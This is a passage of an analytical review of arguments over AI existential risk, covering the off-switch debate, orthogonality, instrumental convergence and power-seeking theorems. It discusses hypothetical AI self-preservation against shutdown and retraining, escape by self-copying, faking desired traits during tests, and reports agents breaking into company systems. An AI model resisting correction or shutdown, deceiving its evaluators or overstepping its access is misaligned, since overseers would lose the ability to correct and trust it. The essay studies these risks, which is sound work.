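For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better. Executives are prominent because they are rich and powerful, and powerful industries such as tobacco have usually played down the dangers of their products. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which is the reverse of what the argument predicts. They also cited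 President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias and fraud. (President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so that piece of evidence has expired.)

They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing prejudice from training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the psychological part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. All of them then rated how much various risks worried them. If worry were a fixed quantity, the catastrophe headlines should have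 lowered concern about harms like bias and job loss.

Those headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In every condition, people were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. Sympathy for the doomsayers probably doesn't explain the result, since Hoes announced it with a reference to "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to that phrase and points out that any bias probably ran in the other direction.

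The experiments show that reading a few headlines does not crowd out other worries. But Gebru and others mostly have in mind cases like a legislature with time for one AI bill, or a foundation deciding which of two charities to fund. The experiments cannot show what happens in those cases, and the evidence that Swoboda and colleagues collected on them is patchier.

Warning of extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find nothing in the warnings that relates to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Coxon's post reached a far larger audience than anything they tested, although a large audience does not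 by itself amount to sustained mobilisation.

### Human failings and the off switch

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati complains that doom scenarios assume people will watch AI grow dangerous and do nothing. Two of the arguments that Swoboda and colleagues examine are attempts to account for what people would do.

According to the argument from human frailty, AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human failings, such as careless design, malicious use or weak regulation. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk, and is worth doing for many other reasons. On this view, there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence.

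Swoboda and colleagues reject the last step because people can work on both human failings and extreme scenarios, and may have to study the scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They also doubt the first step, that the danger comes from human failings. Several research groups, each behaving sensibly, could produce results that are dangerous only in combination. Calling that a human failing too would make the premise true of every accident with any technology, and therefore uninformative. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that ordinary care would reduce many serious risks, but that nobody has shown it would be enough. That seems right, but it barely weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case, since they favour research into AI safety anyway.

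The checkpoints argument is that people would have many chances to stop a superintelligence before it killed anyone. Pinker's version is the shortest: if you are worried about a doomsday computer, don't build one. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, much as people need plants to supply oxygen, until somebody had automated the entire economy. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of misuse.)

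Swoboda and colleagues think that the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists are close to worthless, because it could make money on financial markets, talk people into helping, break into military networks and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to switch it off. They have more hope for the decision not to build one. But people would have to recognise the danger in time and then cooperate, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter proposed. Since they wrote, the Associated Press has reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026, after its agents had probed US government websites. So a company will sometimes stop, but this was a single company acting after an incident.

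They dismiss the later checkpoints because they infer from the definition of superintelligence that it could defeat every human precaution. Collier found the same weakness in Harms's reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that this inference assumes intelligence brings power, which is the point in dispute. Whether an AI could obtain the means to kill everyone is a practical question, and researchers at RAND have studied it as one.

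### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, answered *AI as Normal Technology* at length in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, after which most claims about what AI cannot do would be out of date. It also disputes the earlier essay's arguments on their own terms.

On adoption, they say that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, but that the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis predictor while its doctors are already typing their cases into ChatGPT. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures combine very different uses. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but that included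 transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

The stronger part of their reply is that the scenario depends on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, not on doctors. Laboratories face little regulation and use their newest models immediately, so hospitals' caution wouldn't slow a laboratory that was automating its own research.

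They reject the speed limits too. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so they argue that the two decades driverless cars needed must reflect how badly present AI learns from experience, which could improve. They also see no reason to put the ceiling for forecasting at the level of today's best human teams. A ceiling set in 1980 at the level of the best pundits would have been too low, because researchers later identified unusually good forecasters and found better ways to combine their judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this fits their own view that human ability grows with its tools, and that better tools would help the people in the comparison as well as the AI.

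*AI 2027* discusses control using a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security threats into Mossad and not-Mossad. A good password will stop ordinary criminals, but nothing you do at your keyboard will stop Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies don't rely on passwords alone, and they worry a lot about whether their own staff are loyal, which is their version of the alignment problem. *AI 2027* does treat control as valuable while AI is still close to human ability, and in its scenario a mediocre control system is part of what lets humanity survive.

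They also think it is a mistake to ignore speculative risks. In early March 2020, some commentators dismissed a global Covid pandemic as too speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China. The example is somewhat selective, and they acknowledge that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, proved unfounded. But they are right that being very unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to treat it as safe.

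Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar in kind to earlier technologies. Electricity also spread gradually, but nobody was trying to make it do electrical engineering, whereas developers are trying to build AI that can do AI research.

### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 the two teams published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, wrote the first draft after a workshop where several team members had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

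The statement's central concept is strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both teams agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if someone builds and deploys it within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all.

The remaining disagreement is about whether this will happen. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, of the *AI 2027* team, gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can create strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long contact with the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

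On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to *AI 2027* than their reputations suggest. Both sides consider alignment unsolved and want developers to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Neither would let current systems run nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and they agree that rapid self-improvement in secret could be catastrophic. Given this statement, it is a mistake to cite Narayanan and Kapoor as evidence that there is nothing to worry about. The remaining disagreement is over whether control would still work on systems much more capable than people, and *AI 2027* predicts that it would fail.

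### Adoption and capability in 2026

The evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. American businesses have been slow to adopt AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share of firms using it had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. The gap between using AI and benefiting from it also looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, so writing code was evidently not the main bottleneck.

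Capabilities have moved much faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best leading model scored about 0.5% in March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the foundation's standard conditions. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They had agreed in the joint statement that AI might master this benchmark by 2027 or 2028, but they deny that mastering a benchmark means being able to do a job.

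Their prediction about persuasion has held up less well. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems had out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to charity is not quite acting against your own interests, so the prediction may still be correct as worded. But they based it on the belief that trained people were already near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, and that belief now looks doubtful.

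They named recursive self-improvement as the development that would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. People still supervise the work, so Claude is some way from improving itself unaided, but the increase does suggest that adoption inside an AI laboratory can be very fast.

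A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* attributes to Narayanan a test that may be more telling. He reportedly said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, because it would have skipped the years of product development and adjustment that his account requires. The joint statement sets a similar threshold, since neither team would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

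The figures for ordinary firms support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy, including their view that workers and institutions will have some time to adjust. The figures are much weaker evidence against *AI 2027*, which predicts that the trouble will start in a handful of companies. A survey of American businesses counts Anthropic as a single firm, so even a large change there would barely affect the results.

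## The case that greater intelligence brings no wish to dominate or destroy

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence alone would give an AI much power over the world. Other critics suppose, for the sake of argument, that somebody builds a powerful superintelligence, but deny that it would want to use its power against people. Some of them argue that the urge to dominate came from evolution, so a machine that never evolved would lack it. Others argue that a mind much better than ours at reasoning would also reason better about right and wrong, and would see that it shouldn't destroy anyone. These two arguments don't fit together very well, because if intelligence brings no goals with it, as the argument from evolution requires, then it brings no good goals either.

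### The argument from evolution

In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker argues that people who fear a robot uprising confuse thinking with wanting. Human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. A designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

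Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued the same in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They wrote that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". As examples of other intelligent animals, they cited Asian elephants, whose females live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies while the males fight over mates, and orangutans, which mostly live alone. They concluded that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

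This argument is a good answer to the *Terminator* films, because it shows that nobody should expect an AI to crave power merely because clever apes do. But the animals in these examples are competing with their own kind, and people have mostly harmed other species without any wish to dominate them. Orangutans, for example, have lost much of their forest to palm oil plantations, whose owners wanted to sell palm oil. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to treat people in roughly that way, and the evidence about elephants and testosterone doesn't count against their prediction.

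LeCun and Zador reasoned that AI never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. That argument is also slightly dated. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of text written by humans, who did evolve through natural selection, so the models might pick up some human ambitions.

Pinker calls scenarios like the paper clip maximiser self-refuting. He says they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but stupid enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but misunderstands what its makers meant. He argues that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence, so only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "Grab the waiter" by picking up the waiter.

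Pinker was right about the waiter. Chatbots now interpret that sort of request without trouble, and nobody had to add the ability separately. But he wrongly assumes that the danger lies in misunderstanding. A biologist who uses contraception knows what natural selection "designed" sex to do but doesn't share that aim. Pinker himself distinguishes intelligence from motivation, so an AI could likewise understand what its designers want without caring about it.

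### The robot that fetches coffee

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, replied with an example he had used before. A robot sent for coffee cannot fetch it if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion that followed, which is still one of the few in which leading researchers argued the point directly with each other.

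Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each outcome, and the rewards. The robot in his example gets a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and nothing for anything else. There is a probability p that a human will switch it off on the way, but the robot can prevent this by pressing a button that switches off the human. Its expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever p is above zero.

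LeCun gave five replies:

1. Once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no further reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. A competent designer would also include a way of adding safeguards later.
4. The machine would be physically vulnerable. A virus is much less intelligent than a person but can still kill one.
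5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

Zador added that killing people is a risky way to get coffee, since they may retaliate. He said a robot so powerful that retaliation was no threat would have endless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that he is also trying to avoid robots that nobody can switch off.

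Two of these objections fit easily into the model. Let c be a penalty that the designers attach to harming a human, and r the probability that retaliation stops the coffee from arriving. The robot now presses the button only if

c + r < p

So LeCun is right that a big enough penalty solves Russell's example, and Zador is right that a weak robot should behave well. But r falls as the robot becomes more capable, leaving only the penalty to restrain it. The penalty also covers only harms the designers anticipated, so a robot that talked the human into leaving the room would not be penalised. LeCun's first reply works for a robot fetching a single cup of coffee, but not for one that has to keep an office supplied indefinitely.

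LeCun compared leaving out the safeguards to building a car without brakes, which would kill people but which he thought nobody would be stupid enough to do. Russell said that companies were already doing the equivalent, for example by having social media systems maximise clicks. When LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped doing so years earlier, Russell took this as proof that Facebook had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun found this unremarkable, because engineers notice bad side effects and correct them, as they did after early jetliners lost their wings.

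Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought the disagreement was about whether people could handle misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell would not. He also worried that correction gets harder as systems gain power, since each mistake does more damage and leaves less time to react. That is the best reply to the jetliner comparison, because engineers were still able to study each early crash.

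Alex Turner later complained on his website, TurnTrout, that the participants should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, given what we believe about an AI's likely objectives. One toy example can't settle that question, which now has a formal literature.

### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun also told Bengio in the 2019 discussion that they were "arguing about the sex of angels" until someone had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous AI. AI agents now carry out long tasks by themselves, and in July 2026 some of OpenAI's broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. When Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about incidents like this one, LeCun, who has since founded the company AMI Labs, replied, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed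 leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that on 12 October he told journalists in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction, because AI improves gradually and no superhuman system would suddenly appear.

LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes. But if the agents were only doing what people had asked, then systems with no wish to dominate anyone broke into a company while doing an assigned task, which is the problem Russell's coffee robot illustrates on a smaller scale.

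LeCun thinks that whether AI is safe depends on how people build it. He proposes "objective-driven AI", a machine that can act only to complete objectives that people set, and only within built-in guardrails. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* names the two guardrails he considers essential, submission to humans and empathy. He would add many simpler ones, and The Decoder quotes a rule against swinging an arm near people, "especially if you're holding a kitchen knife". In February 2026 Bengio proposed instead that AI systems should make predictions without having any goals, since goals could give them dangerous drives. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces a post in which LeCun disagreed.

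In LeCun's design, the AI predicts the results of its possible actions, and an intrinsic cost module scores those results. The AI then tries to minimise the total cost over the long run. Designers could build basic drives into the module, including a reward for perceiving joy in nearby humans, which is meant to produce empathy.

The essay *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that LeCun's design does not make an AI safe. For example, a very capable AI rewarded for perceiving joy in people might find that it perceives the most when they are on a permanent dopamine drip. Pinker had mocked that scenario because a clever AI would know better, but under this design an AI could know that nobody wanted the drips and still choose them because they scored best. LeCun could add a rule against drips, but he would then need another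 rule for whatever came next. He told Russell in 2019 that designing good objectives is hard, but that people would find it much easier with machines than with each other because they can modify a machine directly. That is a reasonable hope as long as the machine does not stop people from modifying it.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The orthogonality thesis is an objection to the view that a superintelligence would reason its way to kindness. In Bostrom's version, intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so more or less any degree of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means roughly instrumental reasoning, the skill of finding good ways to reach a goal. The qualifier "more or less" presumably excludes a few paradoxical cases, such as a highly intelligent agent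 whose only goal is to be unintelligent.

The words "possible" and "in principle" limit the thesis to what could exist, so it implies nothing about what is likely. A chess grandmaster could devote a whole career to losing as quickly as possible. Skill at chess doesn't rule this out, and would even help, but nobody expects to meet such a grandmaster. Similarly, a superintelligent paper clip maximiser might be possible but too unlikely to worry about.

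Both sides sometimes forget that the orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. The paper clip maximiser and Pinker's shmoos are both possible minds, but neither example shows how likely a disaster is. If the thesis is true, though, nobody can infer that an AI has good goals merely from how intelligent it is.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, tried to revive that line of argument. They reduce the standard argument to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each.

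An AI could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, but to a greater degree. The claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal is true of instrumental intelligence, which finds means to an end that someone else has supplied. But a generally intelligent agent can also ask whether the end is worth pursuing, as people sometimes do. If the two premises refer to different kinds of intelligence, it doesn't follow from them that a superintelligent AI would threaten humanity.

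Müller and Cannon ask whether instrumental intelligence could be dangerous on its own. They point out that a superhuman chess program threatens nobody, because it never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step back and recognise that electricity, money and its own survival affect its chances of winning. They compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who follows orders, and a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But they question why a machine that can step back that far would not also consider whether winning matters.

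Müller and Cannon illustrate the puzzle with a superintelligent Go program. According to the standard argument, it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. But it could not think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. They call the line between these thoughts arbitrary.

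The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could consider every one of these thoughts but denies that it would accept them all. Anyone can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but more intelligent people are less likely to believe it. To an agent that cares only about Go, "better" means "more games won", and by that standard keeping a promise is often no better than breaking it.

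Häggström also explains why such an agent would keep its goal after thinking about it. If a paper clip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it can only compare the two goals by the standard it has at that moment, which is the number of paper clips. It asks which choice would lead to more of them, and the answer is nearly always to keep its current goal. Häggström calls this goal integrity. He allows exceptions. If a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paper clip it found unless the maximiser converted to ecology, and promised 10^17 paper clips if it did, the maximiser would convert immediately for the sake of the paper clips.

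This explains why a machine might stop where Müller and Cannon think it has no reason to. Being able to reflect on a goal doesn't supply a reason to change it. But the explanation assumes an agent with one fixed final goal, which Häggström concedes is a bit circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow view, he answered that an AI that did so was never really a paper clip maximiser.

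Training may instead leave an AI with a jumble of partly compatible aims, like those people have. It could then use some of these aims to criticise others and arrive at new ones. Müller and Cannon are right that this could happen, but they haven't shown that the new aims would be kind, since that depends on the aims the AI started with.

### What moral realism would have to add

A superintelligence might be certain to become kind if there were a moral truth for it to find. Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone wants or believes. Häggström points out that, besides moral realism being true, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn the moral facts, and knowing them would have to make it act accordingly. He calls these three conditions together the Moral Realism Tall Order, and philosophers dispute each of them.

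In a thought experiment, a Go-playing superintelligence has read all of moral philosophy. When asked whether it is wrong to kill people to win at Go, it says yes and explains why more clearly than any philosopher could. Then it goes back to planning the killings. At which point does the Tall Order rule this machine out?

Moral facts alone don't rule out a superintelligence killing humans, because the killing could be wrong without anyone ever finding out that it was. The moral facts might also be bad for us. Häggström cites a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A perfectly moral AI would then have strong reasons to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are nowhere near the best arrangement. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically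 best, although they don't endorse it.

The machine can predict what people will call wrong in any situation, and it needs to, because people who disapprove of its plans may interfere with them. Whether that ability amounts to knowing that the killing *is* wrong depends on what moral knowledge involves. If recognising that cruelty is wrong takes some capacity for sympathy, a machine could be brilliant at physics, strategy and persuasion without ever recognising it.

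Even if it does know, what it knows has to move it strongly enough to outweigh Go. Kant thought that greater rationality brings stronger moral motivation, while Hume thought that no belief can move anyone without a desire. Human examples are not encouraging. Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery in writing but owned people until he died.

Philosophers on Kant's side can reply that someone who is wholly unmoved hasn't grasped that the act is wrong, and is only repeating the word as other people use it. They may be right, but then the Go machine lacks moral knowledge while still knowing everything it needs to win at Go and to defeat anyone who tries to stop it. So a machine can be clever enough to be dangerous without having moral knowledge. And if these philosophers are wrong, and it is possible to know that an act is wrong without being moved, even a machine with moral knowledge might behave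 badly.

None of this proves the Tall Order false. Reflection has changed some people's minds about slavery, and perhaps more intelligent beings would be better at it. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but still gives it some probability, and he lowers his estimate of the danger accordingly. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, gave the Tall Order a 30% chance of being true, and thought that it would remove the danger completely would lower their estimate to 7%, which is still high enough to worry about.

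### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton disagrees with Pinker and LeCun. He thinks a superintelligence will want to survive and gain control (Fortune, 2025). At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he also rejected the usual plan of keeping AI submissive. "That's not going to work," he said, because systems much smarter than us will find ways around it (ABC 17 News). He said they might control us as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets.

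Hinton's alternative was to give AI something like a maternal instinct. He said the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants", he said, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*.

LeCun called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own. Both think designers should build in something like an instinct, but LeCun's first guardrail is submission to humans, which Hinton thinks will fail. Hinton is counting on the AI to keep caring about people after they can no longer make it obey.

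Hinton returned to the idea in October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife, where he addressed the worry that an AI able to rewrite its own code might delete the instinct. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that he compared such an AI to a mother who longs to sleep when her baby cries but would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. Häggström's goal integrity would work in people's favour here, since an AI that really cared about people would protect its caring for the same reason that a paper clip maximiser protects its interest in paper clips. But in 2025 Hinton said only that "most of them" wouldn't want to get rid of the instinct, as quoted by SaskToday.

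The proposal fits awkwardly with the argument from evolution. Mothers care for their babies because natural selection favoured those who did. An AI that lacks a desire for power because it didn't evolve would lack maternal care for the same reason, so somebody would have to supply it. Hinton admitted that it wasn't yet clear how to do this technically, according to Madata.gr's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού*. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports that researchers still had no reliable method more than a year later.

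Even an AI that cared for people as a good mother cares for her baby might not be entirely welcome, because a mother constantly overrules her baby. People in its care could be safe and loved but still have lost their autonomy, which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count as a failure to survive.

Checking whether an AI had the maternal instinct would also be a problem. At Starmus, Hinton described what he called the Volkswagen effect, after the carmaker that cheated on its emissions tests. An AI that recognised a test could act as if it had the instinct until the test was over.

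## Whether almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power

In an example from Stuart Russell, a robot sent to deliver coffee stops people from switching it off, because it could not deliver the coffee if they did. A machine with almost any other task would seem to have the same reason. Bostrom generalises this in his instrumental convergence thesis, arguing that some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

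He lists five such goals. For an AI that wants only to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, they would work like this:

- Self-preservation. A machine that someone has switched off calculates nothing.
- Goal preservation. If its developers retrained it to write poetry, it would stop producing digits.
- Cognitive enhancement. A cleverer machine might find a faster method.
- Better technology. Faster chips mean more digits per second.
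- Resources. More chips need more electricity, and eventually more land.

Tarsney (2025) suggests in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most or all of these are forms of power-seeking, since each makes an agent better able to get what it wants.

Bostrom infers in a single sentence that an agent will probably do what would help it achieve its goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that it matters how much power an agent would seek. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The argument for an AI catastrophe needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range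 of intelligent agents would probably pursue something like power so far that success would permanently and disastrously disempower humanity.

The claim that power would be useful is easy to defend. The philosophers and computer scientists in this debate mostly disagree about how much more follows from it.

### Counting what each choice leaves open

Suppose an AI has to go through one of two doors. The first leads to three possible outcomes, and the AI can choose any of them. The second leads only to being switched off for good. We know nothing about what the AI wants, so we draw its utility for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be its favourite. Three of the four are behind the first door, so the AI chooses that door, and avoids being switched off, with probability 3/4. With n outcomes behind the first door,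 the probability is n/(n + 1), which is 99.9% when n is 999.

The same result follows without assuming independent draws. Any four different numbers, say 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders. In 18 of them the 9 is behind the first door, and in the other 6 the AI prefers to be off.

The best-known power-seeking theorems, which Alex Turner and colleagues published in 2021, rest on this kind of counting. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a simplified version. An agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ at every step. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

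Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which they subtract because power is about the future. They average over the goals the agent might have. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the door example, if each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the agent stays for ever in the outcome it picks, the first door gives it a power of 0.75 and the second gives it 0.5.

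They then prove two results. First, if the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. Second, when two actions lead to separate regions related in this way, going to the larger region is the best choice at least as often as going to the smaller one. "Most" here means most of the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, like the 18 orders out of 24. An agent that has been shut down can only stay shut down, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

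Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the best policies for agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

### What the theorems leave out

The outcomes behind the first door could be chess, gardening and astronomy. The model doesn't imply that harming people is one of the AI's options, or that it would open up others. Showing either would take a separate argument about the world. Thorstad points out that an agent has power in this model if it is well placed to achieve its goals, which could include benefiting humanity or saving the whales. He also thinks the result about shutdown mostly matters at a later stage of the argument, because it helps explain why people could not easily stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try.

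A more basic difficulty is that training does not produce goals at random. An AI acts on the values it has, and the 23 other ways of arranging them do not affect its behaviour. They would matter only if small changes in training could easily have produced them. Someone who trains a robot to fetch coffee may get a robot that wants something slightly different, but there is no reason to think the robot is equally likely to give coffee the low value it was meant to give spilling it. Belrose and Pope raised much the same objection to counting possible goals.

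Thorstad also tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on an example of Russell's. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. The answer shows that an AI will not necessarily misunderstand a badly worded goal but, like Pinker's waiter, it is weak evidence about what goals a powerful system would have.

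One of Thorstad's objections is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states, or dreams. The agent can move freely between dreams, doing something like counting sheep in each, but it can never leave the network. If there are 1,000 dreams behind the second door and still only three outcomes behind the first, a random agent's favourite outcome is a dream with probability 1,000/1,003, or about 99.7%. By the same reasoning that led it to avoid the off switch, the agent should now choose the second door.

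If that conclusion is right, developers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If it is wrong, the reason is presumably that a sensible agent would see that the dreams are nearly all alike and value them about equally. But then we can predict little about what the agent will do from the number of states, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown. A defender can reply that the futures open to a working machine differ in ways an AI might care about, whereas the dreams do not. That seems right to me as common sense, but it assumes something about which differences AI systems care about, and the theorems were supposed to hold without such an assumption.

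An older model, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares described in 2015, does include people. Its universe is divided into regions, one of them inhabited by humans. Each region contains units of order, and the AI attaches some weight to the units in each. It can burn a unit in one region to get the energy to create a unit in another. An AI that gives no weight to the human region will strip it, and so will an AI that gives it a little weight but gives more to another region. In general, if what happens in a region can change the AI's total utility by at most c, the AI will take resources from that region whenever doing so gains it more than c elsewhere.

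Thorstad replies that the weights are an input to the model. If the designers give the human region the greatest weight, the model predicts that the AI will take resources from everywhere else and send them to people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could answer that people might not enjoy the result, because human preferences are complicated and the AI would push their region to an extreme. They may be right, but that is a claim about how badly training captures human values, and the model does not establish it.

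### What random desires would and would not favour

Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia, assumes for the sake of argument that her desires are random, and asks what would follow. On this assumption, before we learn anything about her desires, we should expect her to like every way the world could go equally. For each one, we should think her as likely to like it more than expected as to like it less by the same amount, and learning how she feels about one shouldn't change what we expect about the others. Sia can also care about her own actions, so if she loves calculating pi, she might prefer not to stop to repurpose humanity's atoms.

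In a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. If she can seize a power station or sit quietly, she has a 50% chance of choosing each. With more options the probabilities can differ, but she has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of choosing each of n options, so the minimum is 25% when there are three.

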